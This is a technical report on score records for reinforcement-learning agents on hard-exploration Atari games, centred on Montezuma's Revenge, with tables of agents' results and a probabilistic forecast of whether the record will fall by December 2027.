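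The method needs a definition of "new" that captures real progress without counting every slightly different screen, which would make the archive grow without limit. After trying many combinations of size and shading, Ecoffet and colleagues settled on their shrunken gray images, in which similar screens look identical. This choice may be one reason the same approach worked much less well on Pitfall!.

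In the second phase, which Ecoffet and colleagues call robustification, the agent turns the best routes it has found into a policy that can cope with sticky actions. It uses Salimans and Chen's method of working backward from the end of a game, but with its own games instead of a person's. The finished policies scored 43,763 on average, compared with 17,500 for the best single game by any earlier agent with a novelty bonus.

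### Seven years without a record

No agent is known to have beaten Go-Explore's score between January 2019 and March 2026. *First return, then explore* reported 43,791 for the same method, but that is only 0.06% above the earlier score, too small a gain to count as a new record. Researchers kept working on the game during these years, mostly with goals other than a higher score.

DeepMind's Never Give Up and Agent57, both from early 2020, scored around 10,000 points without resets. Never Give Up combines two novelty bonuses. The first compares the current screen with earlier screens from the same game and starts over with each new game, so the agent is still rewarded for returning to distant rooms it has visited many times. The second is the RND bonus, which fades over the whole of training. Never Give Up also trains a family of policies together, ranging from one that maximizes only points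 to others that weight novelty heavily.

Agent57 adds separate estimates of future points and future novelty, which makes learning more stable. It also has a controller that chooses among the policies based on their recent scores. Its designers wanted a single agent that would pass the human reference score on all 57 games. Scoring 5,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge would serve that goal as well as scoring 50,000, so they had little reason to pursue the record.

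Its successor, MEME (2022), was meant to reach the same level with about 200 times less practice. It scored 9,429, according to Mhammedi and Cohan. BYOL-Hindsight (2023) was built to cope better with randomness, which had made the older prediction bonuses fail. It scored about 14,500, barely more than the 14,415 that RND's best single run averaged in 2018.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) replaced RND's random target with one that keeps learning from the screens the agent sees. Its usually quoted score on Montezuma's Revenge is 21,565. The paper reports both average and maximum scores, but 21,565 would not be a record as either, because it is only about half of Go-Explore's mean.

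Other researchers looked at how quickly an agent starts to score. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) presents an agent that earns a bonus when its predictions improve, so watching static on a screen soon stops earning one. Burda and colleagues had considered this idea in 2018 but judged that it took too much computation to use at scale. The newer agent made progress on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. The 2025 paper also tested a version of Never Give Up rebuilt from its published description, which scored nothing in 50 million steps. That result is little evidence about the original, which trained for tens of billions of frames.

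Wayfarer, which Lintunen and Machado published in October 2026, has to learn from a single copy of the game in 200 million frames. It learns skills called options, each lasting several moves, and chooses between these and single moves. When it had seen only the first room, it already had options for descending ladders and travelling along ropes, and these also worked in rooms it had never entered. With them, the agent can reach the first key in a handful of decisions instead of about 70.

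Wayfarer averaged 4,187 points. DreamerV3, a strong agent that learns partly from imagined experience, averaged 1,829 in the same comparison, and DQN averaged 0. Wayfarer's mean is slightly below the human reference of 4,753, but its median run, at 5,108, is above it. Progress under a fixed budget therefore looks much slower than the main series suggests. If Choi and colleagues' figure is right, the pseudo-count agent had already averaged 3,439 after 100 million frames in 2016, though its test was easier because it lacked the sticky actions used in Wayfarer's.

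### Agents built on language models

Researchers have also applied language models to the game, but mostly to test something other than the full score. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confines its agent to the first room, where it can earn at most 400 points, 100 for the key and 300 for opening a door. *Mind-Studio* (2026) tests models of the game written as runnable programs. It measures progress by eight milestones, which begin at the foot of the first ladder and end when the character leaves the room.

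Neither result would qualify for the unaided record, even with a higher score, because both agents use domain knowledge. The milestones in *Mind-Studio* are short programs that read the positions of objects such as the rope and the door. The other agent uses a human-written list of facts about the room, such as whether the character is on the left ladder.

Intelligent Go-Explore (2025) is more closely related to the record holders. According to *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026), it uses a large pretrained model to read the archive and choose where to return, what to try there and which discoveries to keep. Consulting the model for every decision makes the method expensive. Carlson's agent, which also builds on Go-Explore, favors places on the edge of a region that it has surrounded but never entered. On Montezuma's Revenge, it entered such rooms sooner in five of six comparisons, but they are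 rare in the game, so the score did not change.

### A population of explorers

GowU (Go-With-Uncertainty) ended the plateau. Mhammedi and Cohan's paper first appeared in March 2026, and the figures here come from its May revision. Like Go-Explore, GowU explores with resets and learns a policy only afterwards, but it uses a population of saved games instead of an archive.

On Montezuma's Revenge the population consists of 128 saved games, called particles, in four groups of 32. Exploration proceeds in short rounds:

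1. Each particle plays for 5 to 15 steps. It picks one action at random and mostly repeats it, with a different random action about one time in five. It stops early if it earns points.
2. GowU picks a winner in each group. The winner is the surviving particle with the most points. If several are tied, it is the one whose current screen is least familiar, as measured by RND's prediction error.
3. Every particle that lost a life becomes a copy of the winner. The other survivors carry on from where they are.
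4. If the whole group has died, each particle goes back to a saved state from one to three rounds earlier and tries again.

After 10 to 20 rounds, all the particles in a group become copies of its winner. A group with fewer points than the best particle so far also restarts from that particle. Points are rare in this game, so most particles are tied on score and unfamiliarity usually determines the winner. When a particle finds points, the rest of the population soon restarts from it.

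Mhammedi and Cohan explain why copying survivors works with an idealised example. Imagine a path with D forks, where one branch at each fork continues the path and the other leads into a trap. A lone explorer that chooses at random reaches the end with probability 1/2ᴰ, or about one in a million for 20 forks. Now send a population down the same path. Inside the traps, two thirds of the explorers die at every step, and copies of randomly chosen survivors take their places. If x is the share of the population on the right path at one fork, the expected share at the next is:

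3x / (2(1 + 2x))

The share of the population on the right path starts at 1, falls to 1/2, then 3/8, then 9/28, and settles at 1/4. It stays near 1/4 however long the path is, because explorers keep dying in the traps but not on the path. The population needed to be confident of success grows only with the logarithm of D. The example favors GowU because wrong turns are quickly fatal. Mhammedi and Cohan note that for any fixed search strategy, someone could construct a tree that defeats it.

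GowU always prefers more points, which could lead it to waste its keys on the nearest doors, as RND did. One likely reason it avoids getting stuck is that the key in the first room comes back after a while. Mhammedi and Cohan designed GowU for tasks in which a surviving explorer can nearly always still make progress, and the returning key helps make Montezuma's Revenge such a task.

GowU's exploration phase ran 100 times with different random seeds, for 400 million frames each. The best sequence from each run scored 98,249 points on average. The average was already 48,444 after 100 million frames and 76,014 after 200 million. Go-Explore's exploration runs had averaged 57,439 after 1.2 billion frames, so GowU passed that average in at most a sixth as many frames. GowU also had to explore with sticky actions, which Go-Explore did not. Each GowU run took about 11 hours on 128 ordinary processors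 and one specialised chip.

When Mhammedi and Cohan chose winners among the survivors at random instead of using the measure of unfamiliarity, exploration never got past the first level. Leaving out the step that gathers a whole group around its winner hurt exploration almost as much. These tests used only eight seeds each, but the differences were large.

For the second phase, Mhammedi and Cohan divided the 100 sequences into ten sets of ten and trained policies on each set with the backward method. They repeated each training run with five seeds and averaged the results. This gave ten scores with the following spread:

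| Measure across the ten distillation runs | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean | 196,312 |
| Standard deviation | 49,670 |
| Median | 189,151 |
| Worst run | 130,501 |
| Best run | 263,111 |

The ten runs varied so much that the standard error of the mean is about 15,700 points, so the size of the jump is uncertain. There was clearly a jump, though, because even the worst run scored three times as much as Go-Explore, and the best six times.

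The policies scored twice as much as the sequences they learned from. During training, they could keep playing for a while after matching part of a sequence, and a policy that has learned to clear levels can presumably continue past the end of its examples.

GowU used 19 to 24 billion frames in total, compared with about 25 billion for its predecessor, Go-Explore. It used 4 billion for ten exploration runs and the other 15 to 20 billion to train a policy, whereas Go-Explore had used most of its frames for exploration.

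### The shape of the series

Four of the five records date from the 31 months between June 2016 and January 2019, and three of those came in about the last three months. These three were not fully independent, since RND and CoEX were concurrent projects that both started from the count-based agents of 2016. The record rose about 12-fold from the pseudo-count agent to Go-Explore.

The record then stayed unchanged for 86 months, apart from the small revision to Go-Explore's own score. It was that high because Go-Explore used resets. Among agents that play every game from the start, the best known mean score has risen by only about a quarter since late 2018, from 11,540 to roughly 14,500. GowU raised the record by a factor of about 4.5, the largest proportional increase since the record was near zero. No result published up to December 2026 appears to have exceeded GowU's score.

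## How have records moved on the other hard games, and how much room is left?

GowU, which raised the record on Montezuma's Revenge about 4.5-fold in March 2026, also set records on Pitfall! and Venture. Before that, most of the records on the other hard games came from two DeepMind papers published weeks apart in early 2020, *Never Give Up* and the Agent57 paper.

Both papers tested their agents with random waits, an easier test than sticky actions that still counts for the unaided record.

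In the Agent57 paper, Badia and colleagues also published scores for several variants, some of which beat Agent57 on particular games. One was Never Give Up with separate networks for estimating points and novelty. Another had no novelty bonus and combined R2D2 with Agent57's controller, which chooses a discount factor for each game. The table leaves out the lower scores of earlier agents.

| Game | First published | Agent | Mean score | Test | Jump ratio |
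|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitfall! | February 2020 | Never Give Up | 8,400 | random waits | – |
| Pitfall! | March 2020 | Agent57 | 18,756 | random waits | 2.2 |
| Pitfall! | March 2026 | GowU (disputed) | 101,972 | sticky actions | 5.4 |
| Venture | October 2018 | RND | 1,859 | sticky actions | – |
| Venture | March 2020 | Never Give Up, separate networks | 3,249 | random waits | at most 1.7 |
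| Venture | March 2026 | GowU | 6,436 | sticky actions | 2.0 |
| Private Eye | February 2020 | Never Give Up | about 100,000 | random waits | – |
| Solaris | March 2020 | R2D2 with controller | 67,306 | random waits | – |
| Gravitar | March 2020 | R2D2 with controller | 21,068 | random waits | 1.3 |
| Skiing | March 2020 | R2D2 with controller | −3,851 | random waits | – |
| Skiing | April 2020 | Go-Explore | about −3,660 | sticky actions | – |
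| Freeway | by March 2020 | Several agents | 34.0 | random waits | – |

### Pitfall!

Until 2020, the best unaided agents on Pitfall! scored 0 points by avoiding every penalty. RND averaged −3. Never Give Up was the first to find treasure regularly, and Agent57 then more than doubled its score. Agent57's mean of 18,756 is imprecise, because the spread across its six runs was 9,784 points. It is also the highest average the agent reached at any time in training, so it somewhat overstates the agent's performance.

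Mhammedi and Cohan compare GowU's 101,972 points with 6,945 for Go-Explore, 7,821 for MEME and about 16,200 for BYOL-Hindsight. They use MEME instead of its predecessor, Agent57, which had scored higher than all three of those systems. MEME was built to learn from less practice, as the title of its paper, *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), suggests. GowU's jump ratio should be measured against Agent57, which makes it 5.4, not the 6.3 that a comparison with BYOL-Hindsight gives.

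Counting only scores with sticky actions, a stricter test, would give more records and a larger final jump. Go-Explore would hold the record from 2020. MEME would raise it by 13% in September 2022, BYOL-Hindsight would double it two months later, and GowU would then multiply it by 6.3.

BYOL-Hindsight builds on the agent from *BYOL-Explore* (2022), which earns a bonus when it fails to predict its own compressed description of the screens a few steps ahead. That agent beat the human reference on the ten hardest exploration games, but it works best where events are fairly predictable. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) describes the change that makes BYOL-Hindsight more robust. After each step, the agent uses the outcome to infer an extra variable that represents the part due to chance. Training keeps this variable independent of the situation and the action. The agent then uses the variable to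 reconstruct the outcome, so pure chance no longer produces an error or a bonus.

### RECODE and the end of Pitfall!

The record history for Pitfall! has a gap in May 2023, when *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues) presented RECODE, the first agent to reach the game's end screen within the time limit.

RECODE returns to the idea of counting visits, but it counts visits to groups of similar situations. Its memory holds 50,000 of these clusters, each with a count. At every step it does the following:

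1. A network converts the current screen into a list of numbers. The network learns by guessing which action the agent took between two successive screens, so it has little reason to record things the agent cannot affect, such as the clock in Pitfall!.
2. The agent adds up the counts of nearby clusters, giving more weight to closer ones. The result, N, estimates how often it has been in situations like this one.
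3. It receives a bonus of 1/(√N + 0.01).
4. If the situation is close to an existing cluster, that cluster's count rises by one and its center moves slightly toward the new situation. If no cluster is close, the agent starts a new one with probability 0.05. The new cluster replaces an old one, usually one with few visits.

For example, if the only nearby cluster matches the current situation exactly and has a count of 99, N is 100 and the bonus is about 0.1. With a count of 0, N is 1 and the bonus is about 0.99. All counts shrink a little at each step, so the agent eventually discards clusters it no longer visits.

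Never Give Up had a similar memory but erased it after every game, and it relied on RND's bonus to track novelty across games. RECODE's memory covers thousands of games. Saade and colleagues tested Never Give Up's two parts separately. An agent with only the memory of the current game could not solve Montezuma's Revenge, where it needs to remember earlier games. The RND bonus alone was not enough to solve Pitfall!, because too much of the screen changes whatever the agent does. RECODE handled both games with one bonus.

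Saade and colleagues plot RECODE's scores as learning curves, so an exact score isn't available for the table. If the end screen is the one that follows the last treasure, RECODE's best games scored close to the maximum, and its mean may have been far above Agent57's. GowU's jump ratio of 5.4 is therefore best treated as an upper estimate. RECODE played with random waits rather than sticky actions, which may be why Mhammedi and Cohan add the condition "when using sticky actions" when they call Pitfall! largely unsolved.

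GowU's result is more precise. Each of its ten training runs averaged between 97,090 and 105,589 points, so even the worst scored five times as much as Agent57. The sequences found during exploration averaged only 54,440 points, and the policies trained on them scored nearly twice that. The entry remains disputed because GowU explored with the clock stopped and treated any loss of points as failure.

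### Venture

In Venture, the player collects treasure from rooms guarded by monsters. Enemies pursue a player who lingers, so an agent has to explore some rooms quickly.

GowU's 6,436 points give a jump ratio of 2.0 over the 3,249 reached by the Never Give Up variant with separate networks. The variant's score comes from only three runs, but the jump is not in doubt, since GowU's worst run averaged 4,743. Mhammedi and Cohan's strongest comparison is MEME, whose 2,583 points would give a ratio of 2.5, but Agent57 had already scored slightly more than MEME, with 2,624.

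The objections to GowU on the other two games hardly apply to Venture. Its only special rule there was to treat a lost life as failure, which is common practice. Venture is therefore the clearest evidence that the method itself is a large improvement.

### The other five games

Never Give Up's score of about 100,000 on Private Eye has been hard to beat. Agent57 averaged 79,716, with a spread of 29,515 between runs, and Go-Explore reached about 95,800 with sticky actions. R2D2 with the controller scored exactly 40,700 in every run, which suggests it always got stuck at the same point in the game.

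On Skiing, the controller helped because it could select a high discount factor. Badia and colleagues write that R2D2 also beat the human reference with a fixed discount factor of 0.9999, but their table lists −4,596 for that agent, slightly below the human's −4,336.9. With the controller, R2D2 scored −3,851. Go-Explore improved on this a month later, according to *First return, then explore*.

Scores on Solaris, a space combat game, improved with a different change. R2D2 and Agent57 learn from short stretches of past play, and Badia and colleagues doubled these stretches from 80 steps to 160. Agent57's score rose from 17,254 to 44,200, and R2D2 with the controller scored 67,306.

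The same agent raised the record on Gravitar modestly, from 15,700 to 21,068. On Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the agent and Rainbow both scored 34.0 in every run.

Saade and colleagues reported in 2023 that RECODE matched or exceeded the best earlier results on hard exploration games, so one or more of these 2020 records may be out of date. It is safer to treat the 2020 scores as lower limits on the current records than as exact values.

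### Wayfarer's score of zero on Pitfall!

In October 2026, seven months after GowU averaged over 100,000 points on Pitfall!, Lintunen and Machado published a comparison in which no agent scored above zero on that game. The two results are compatible because the agents had very different opportunities to learn.

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on the ten games of the challenging set, with sticky actions and five runs per game. Wayfarer used the same settings for every game and learned from a single copy of each game over 200 million frames. Its score is the average over the last tenth of training, so it includes the effect of the agent's exploratory moves. The table compares it with DreamerV3 and Rainbow on six of the games.

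| Game | Wayfarer | DreamerV3 | Rainbow | Unaided record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitfall! | −3.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 101,972 |
| Venture | 1,619 | 0 | 0 | 6,436 |
| Private Eye | 34,418 | 26,287 | 160 | about 100,000 |
| Solaris | 1,935 | 5,829 | 2,055 | 67,306 |
| Skiing | −29,709 | −29,961 | −14,730 | about −3,660 |
| Freeway | 33.7 | 33.4 | 34.0 | 34.0 |

Rainbow and DreamerV3 ran under slightly different conditions. Rainbow played without sticky actions, had fewer actions to choose from and received information about lives, all of which may have helped it. DreamerV3 collected experience from several copies of the game at once.

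GowU had a much larger frame budget than Wayfarer. It explored Pitfall! for up to 600 million frames per run, and each final policy learned from ten runs. Exploration alone therefore took up to 6 billion frames, or 30 times Wayfarer's entire budget. GowU could also return to saved states, while Wayfarer had to start each new game from the beginning.

Agent57 scored on Pitfall! without resets, so they are not essential, but it played 256 copies of the game at once and needed more than 5 billion frames to pass the human reference. No experiment has separated the effects of resets, parallel play and frame count on this game, although a budget of 200 million frames is clearly a severe limit.

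Wayfarer learned some useful skills in Pitfall!, but none of them took the agent as far as a treasure, so its score didn't reflect this progress. A fifth of the way through training, it had one skill that crossed a deadly pool, another that jumped over holes and climbed back out after a fall, and a third that explored underground. In Private Eye, a single skill led the detective to the gun after 6% of training, and the agent's score rose well above Rainbow's.

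Wayfarer and DreamerV3 both scored far worse than random play on Skiing. Wayfarer's weakness here is its discount factor of 0.99, at which a penalty half a minute away counts for almost nothing.

The record on Pitfall! is about 102,000, but it is zero if the forecasting question limits the agent to one copy of the game and 200 million frames. In that case a jump ratio is useless, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

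### How much higher the scores can go

On Pitfall!, the human reference score is 6,463.7 points, less than 6% of the maximum, so an agent can be "superhuman" and still miss nearly all treasure. Human world records, which Toromanoff and colleagues collected for their SABER standard, give a better idea of what is possible.

A few games have a known maximum score. Pitfall! contains 32 treasures, eight at each value of 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 points, for a total of 112,000. The human record is 114,000 because players start with 2,000 points. The ALE counts only changes in the score, so an agent can earn at most 112,000. On Skiing, the best possible score is −3,272.

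For the remaining games, the table measures the room left against the human world record. Skiing's ratio uses human-normalised scores, since a ratio of two negative scores would be misleading.

| Game | Human reference | Human world record | Known maximum | Unaided record | Jump ratio to maximum or world record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 69,571.3 | 101,800 | – | about 100,000 | 1.02 |
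| Skiing | −4,336.9 | −3,272 | −3,272 | about −3,660 | 1.03 |
| Pitfall! | 6,463.7 | 114,000 | 112,000 | 101,972 | 1.10 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 38 | – | 34.0 | 1.12 |
| Solaris | 12,326.7 | 111,420 | – | 67,306 | 1.7 |
| Venture | 1,187.5 | 38,900 | – | 6,436 | 6.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753.3 | 1,219,200 | – | 196,312 | 6.2 |
| Gravitar | 3,351.4 | 162,850 | – | 21,068 | 7.7 |

The first four games have little room left for improvement. GowU's mean on Pitfall! is 10,028 points below the maximum, the value of two to five treasures, so the score cannot rise again by as much as it did last time. On Skiing, each point is a hundredth of a second, so the remaining gap is less than four seconds, which is smaller than the penalty for missing one gate.

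Private Eye and Freeway have no established maximum, but their rules limit the score. A game of Private Eye ends when the player solves the case, and Freeway gives the player a fixed time to cross the road. Several agents score exactly 34 on Freeway, which may be the practical limit in the ALE. The human record of 38 could come from an easier setting of the game.

Pitfall! belongs in this group only if GowU's disputed score counts. Without it, the highest exact figure is Agent57's 18,756, and the largest possible jump ratio would be 6.0 instead of 1.10. RECODE's result suggests that the true limit is below 6.0 even if GowU is excluded.

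Venture, Gravitar and Montezuma's Revenge have far more room. Their ratios are not a limit, because an agent may outscore every human. Go-Explore did this on Montezuma's Revenge using domain knowledge, averaging 1,731,645 points, which is 8.8 times the record set without it. A jump of that size is therefore possible in principle. Solaris is in between, with room for a moderate jump before an agent matches the best human.

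The usual half-hour time limit may stop an agent before it reaches any of these figures, because human record holders could often play for as long as they survived.

### Whether the games jump together

If one new method tends to raise scores on several games, records on different games are not independent. The broadest statistical evidence comes from Aitchison and colleagues, who compared the scores of 62 algorithms across the standard Atari games. Many games were closely related, and the highest correlation was between Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, two maze games with similar rules. Five games explained 71.5% of the variation in log scores across the whole set.

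Scores on the same five games were poor predictors of scores on the hard exploration games. Solaris, Venture and Freeway were the least predictable of all. Skiing had negative correlations of about −0.5 with four games, including Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, so algorithms that did well on those tended to do worse on Skiing. A likely reason is that an agent can easily learn to race downhill and ignore the gates.

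These results show that scores on the hard games do not track scores on the easy ones. They are much weaker evidence on whether scores on the hard games track each other. Most algorithms in the sample scored close to zero on games such as Pitfall!, so any correlation would depend on a handful of agents.

Aitchison and colleagues also published formulas that predict each game's score from scores on ten others, and these contain one faint hint of a common pattern. The weight on Name This Game, an underwater action game, is negative for Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Venture, Solaris and Gravitar. An agent that did unusually well on Name This Game, given its other scores, would therefore have a lower predicted score on all six. But the weight is also negative for Defender, an ordinary shooting game, and such weights are unreliable when the predictors are closely related.

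The variants that Badia and colleagues tested are more informative because they show which changes affect scores on which games. MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, is included for comparison.

| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Venture | Private Eye | Skiing | Solaris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never Give Up, separate networks | 11,540 | 15,195 | 3,249 | 63,953 | −19,818 | 44,771 |
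| R2D2 with controller | 3,000 | 0 | 2,259 | 40,700 | −3,851 | 67,306 |
| Agent57 | 9,352 | 18,756 | 2,624 | 79,716 | −4,203 | 44,200 |
| MuZero | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 15,300 | −29,968 | 57 |

Agents score higher on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Venture and Private Eye with a novelty bonus, although the gain is much larger on some of these games than on others. They score best on Skiing and Solaris without one. An advance in exploration should therefore raise scores on several of the first four games, while an advance in handling delayed reward should mainly help on Skiing and Solaris.

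Even within the first group, a method can work on one game and fail on another. RND, for example, set a record on Montezuma's Revenge but found nothing on Pitfall!.

The dates of the records also suggest shared causes. The Agent57 paper raised the record on five of the seven games in the first table, using three different agents. GowU raised the record on all three Atari games on which Mhammedi and Cohan tested it. They published no scores for Private Eye, Solaris or Gravitar, so the lack of new records on those games is not evidence that GowU couldn't set them.

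GowU's three records came from one method in one paper, so counting them as three independent events would make breakthroughs look more frequent than they are. The number of papers that set a record is a better measure of how often new methods succeed. The number of records a paper can break also depends partly on how many games it tested.

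## How often does a record fall, and by how much does it rise?

Agents have beaten the unaided record on Montezuma's Revenge four times since June 2016, and the new score was typically about 2.7 times the old one. On that basis, there is about a 69% chance that the record will still be 196,312 in December 2027. This estimate depends on which records count and when the count begins.

The forecast combines the chance of a new record with the size of the jump if one comes. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, divide the problem the same way and test the approach on speedruns, in which people try to finish a video game as fast as possible. Their forecasts eight weeks ahead had an average error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for a forecast of no change. But each of their speedrun series had at least 50 records, while Montezuma's Revenge has had only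 a handful.

### The chance of a new record

The simplest model, called a Poisson process, assumes that records arrive at random at a constant average rate of λ per year. Divide the next h years into m short intervals. The chance of a record in each is about λh/m, so the chance of none in any of them is (1 − λh/m)ᵐ. As the intervals become shorter, this approaches:

P(no record in h years) = exp(−λh)

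If n records fell in the past T years, the natural estimate of the rate is λ = n/T. The count starts in June 2016, when the pseudo-count agent set a record. That record doesn't count towards n, because a window that starts at a record is certain to contain it. RND, PPO+CoEX, Go-Explore and GowU each set a new record in the 10.5 years up to December 2026, so n is 4 and λ is 0.38 per year. The chance of no record in the next 12 months is exp(−0.38), or 68%.

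This treats the rate as known, although four records are also compatible with a rate half as high or nearly twice as high. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, average over the possible rates instead:

1. Before looking at the data, give every rate λ a weight of 1/λ. This choice produces the same forecast whether one measures time in months or years.
2. Multiply each weight by the likelihood of the data at that rate. For n records in T years, this is proportional to λⁿe^(−λT), so the weight becomes λⁿ⁻¹e^(−λT).
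3. Average the chance of no record, e^(−λh), using these weights.

The average is one integral divided by another:

∫λⁿ⁻¹e^(−λ(T+h)) dλ / ∫λⁿ⁻¹e^(−λT) dλ

Both run over all positive rates. Since ∫λⁿ⁻¹e^(−λa) dλ equals (n − 1)!/aⁿ, the factorials cancel and leave:

P(no record in h years) = (T/(T + h))ⁿ

For the next 12 months, this gives a (126/138)⁴, or 69%, chance of no record, almost the same as before. The two formulas differ more over longer periods. The chance of no record in ten years is 2% if the rate is known and 7% if it isn't, because the true rate may be low.

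Forecasters often use an older formula, Laplace's rule of succession. After S successes in N trials, it puts the chance of success in the next trial at (S + 1)/(N + 2). Time has no natural division into trials, so the result depends on the trial length chosen. Sevilla and Erdil imagine a region with no earthquakes in the past decade. The chance of another quiet decade is 67% if a trial is a decade, but 52% if a trial is a year. For Montezuma's Revenge, the rule gives a 67% chance of no record in the next year if a trial is a year, and 63% if a trial is a month.

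Sevilla and Erdil also recommend adding one imaginary record to the count, which would raise the exponent from 4 to 5 and lower the 69% to 63%. They leave it out of their worked examples with several earthquakes in Chile, and it is also left out of the forecasts below.

Without the imaginary record, the formula would make a first success impossible when n is zero. Lintunen and Machado know of no agent that has learned from a single copy of Pitfall! and averaged more than zero points. Counting from June 2013, that is 162 months without a success. The chance of another year without one is therefore 162/174, or 93%, and the chance of a first success is 7%. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* warns that the rule typically overstates the chance of unprecedented events, and recommends choosing a lower starting probability based on comparable cases or common sense. The 7% has some of this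 problem because it depends almost entirely on the imaginary record.

### The size of a jump

Jump ratios are easiest to compare on a log scale, where a doubling from 5,000 points is as large as a doubling from 100,000.

| Record | Jump ratio | Natural log |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 2.20 | 0.79 |
| PPO+CoEX | 1.42 | 0.35 |
| Go-Explore | 3.79 | 1.33 |
| GowU (disputed) | 4.49 | 1.50 |

The mean of the logs is 0.99, which corresponds to a jump ratio of e^0.99, or 2.7. Their standard deviation is 0.53. If the logs follow a normal distribution, half of all jumps have a ratio between 1.9 and 3.8. This distribution also gives a 3% chance of a ratio below 1, which is impossible for a new record, but the error is small enough to ignore.

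The typical jump is the fourth root of the product of the ratios, which is 196,312/3,700, so it depends only on the first and last scores in the series. Disagreements about the scores in between affect only the spread. For example, using 10,070 for RND instead of 8,152 leaves the typical jump at 2.7 but raises the standard deviation to 0.61.

The last score is not certain, because another version of Mhammedi and Cohan's paper gives GowU a mean of 182,672. That would make its jump ratio 4.2 and the typical jump 2.65. The difference is small compared with the spread between jumps.

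The list leaves out the 346-fold jump of 2016, which started from a record close to zero. Including it would raise the typical jump to a factor of 7.1 and imply that a quarter of future jumps will be more than 32-fold. A 32-fold jump from today's record would bring it to more than six million points, five times the human world record.

### A forecast from February 2021

On 14 February 2021, the record was 43,791. A forecaster at that time could have counted three records in the 56 months since June 2016. A new record was typically 2.3 times the previous one, and the three ratios had a standard deviation of 0.49 on the log scale.

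The chance of no new record was (56/67)³, or 58%, over the next 11 months and (56/80)³, or 34%, over 24 months. Combining these chances with the jump sizes gives the quartiles of the score. Over 11 months, the record had a 58% chance of staying at 43,791, so the lower quartile and the median are both 43,791. The upper quartile is about 40% of the way up the distribution of new records, where the jump ratio is 2.0.

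| | 11 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| No change, rate treated as known | 55% | 28% |
| No change, rate uncertain | 58% | 34% |
| Lower quartile | 43,791 | 43,791 |
| Median | 43,791 | about 70,000 |
| Upper quartile | about 88,000 | about 116,000 |
| Outcome | 43,791 | 43,791 |

The outcomes come from two questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) was for 14 January 2022 and resolved at 43,800 (rounded). *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) was for 14 February 2023 and resolved at 43,791.

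The method favored the correct outcome at 11 months but not at 24. This is a weak test, because the shorter window lies inside the longer one and the outcome at 24 months still had a 34% chance. It was more surprising that the record lasted until March 2026, which the formula gave only an 11% chance in February 2021.

The quartiles in the table assume at most one jump, but under the model, the chance of two or more records in 24 months was 35%, about the same as the chance of none. Allowing for several jumps would have raised the median to about 93,000 and the upper quartile to about 231,000, even further from the outcome.

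### A forecast from December 2026

The same steps give a 69.5% chance that the record will not change by December 2027, so the forecast's lower quartile and median are both 196,312.

The upper quartile is the score with 75% of the probability at or below it. The record has a 69.5% chance of not changing, so the other 5.5 percentage points come from the 30.5% chance of a new record. This puts the upper quartile at the 18th percentile of the jump distribution (5.5 / 30.5). On a normal curve, that is 0.91 standard deviations below the mean, so the log of the jump ratio is 0.99 − 0.91 × 0.53, or about 0.51. The ratio is therefore 1.67, and the upper quartile is about 327,000.

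If a new record is set, its median forecast is 530,000, and the middle half of the distribution runs from about 371,000 to 756,000. A forecaster who reports a single number has to choose between the most likely outcome, 196,312, and an average of the possible outcomes, which is itself unlikely to occur.

The possibility of more than one record matters less over a year than it did over 24 months in 2021. Under the model, the chance is 6%, and allowing for it would raise the upper quartile only to about 354,000.

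### How much the counting choices matter

The next table repeats the December 2026 forecast with one choice changed at a time.

| Choice | Records | Months | Chance of no change in 12 months | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | 126 | 69% | 327,000 |
| One imaginary record added | 5 | 126 | 63% | 412,000 |
| Rise from 43,763 to 43,791 counted | 5 | 126 | 63% | 320,000 |
| Count begins in June 2013 | 5 | 162 | 70% | 319,000 |
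| Three games pooled | 8 | 306 | 74% | 239,000 |
| GowU excluded | 3 | 126 | 76% | 43,791 |

The main series leaves out the 2020 rise from 43,763 to 43,791. Counting it makes new records look more frequent but smaller, with the typical jump ratio falling from 2.7 to 2.2. These two effects nearly cancel in the upper quartile, but in the February 2021 forecast, counting the rise would have lowered the chance of no change from 58% to 49% over 11 months and from 34% to 24% over 24 months. A forecasting question should therefore state how large a rise must be to count.

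Starting in June 2013 adds three years and one record, set by the pseudo-count agent. This hardly changes the 2027 forecast, but it would have raised the February 2021 figures to 64% and 40%. The size calculation still leaves out the 346-fold jump.

The count from 2013 is also less reliable. HyperAI's *Atari Games On Atari 2600 Montezumas Revenge*, a ranking of published results, lists scores of 84 for the agent Gorila and 142 for the agent MP-EB. Both are above the 2013 record of 10.7, but the main series omits them because they are so close to zero. Including them would add one or two records, depending on which came first, and lower the 70% to 65% or 61%. Starting the count in 2016 avoids deciding whether a rise from 10.7 to 84 is a breakthrough.

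Excluding GowU changes the current record as well as the count. The record from January 2019 would still stand after 95 months, and all three quartiles of the forecast would be 43,791.

### Pooling games

Montezuma's Revenge has had few records, so this estimate adds Pitfall! and Venture, where GowU also set records. The tables give two jumps for each of these games. Pitfall! adds the 82 months since Never Give Up's score of February 2020, and Venture adds the 98 months since RND's score of October 2018. Together with the 126 months for Montezuma's Revenge, this makes eight records in 306 game-months. The chance that the record on any given one of the three games survives the next 12 months is (306/318)⁸, or 74%.

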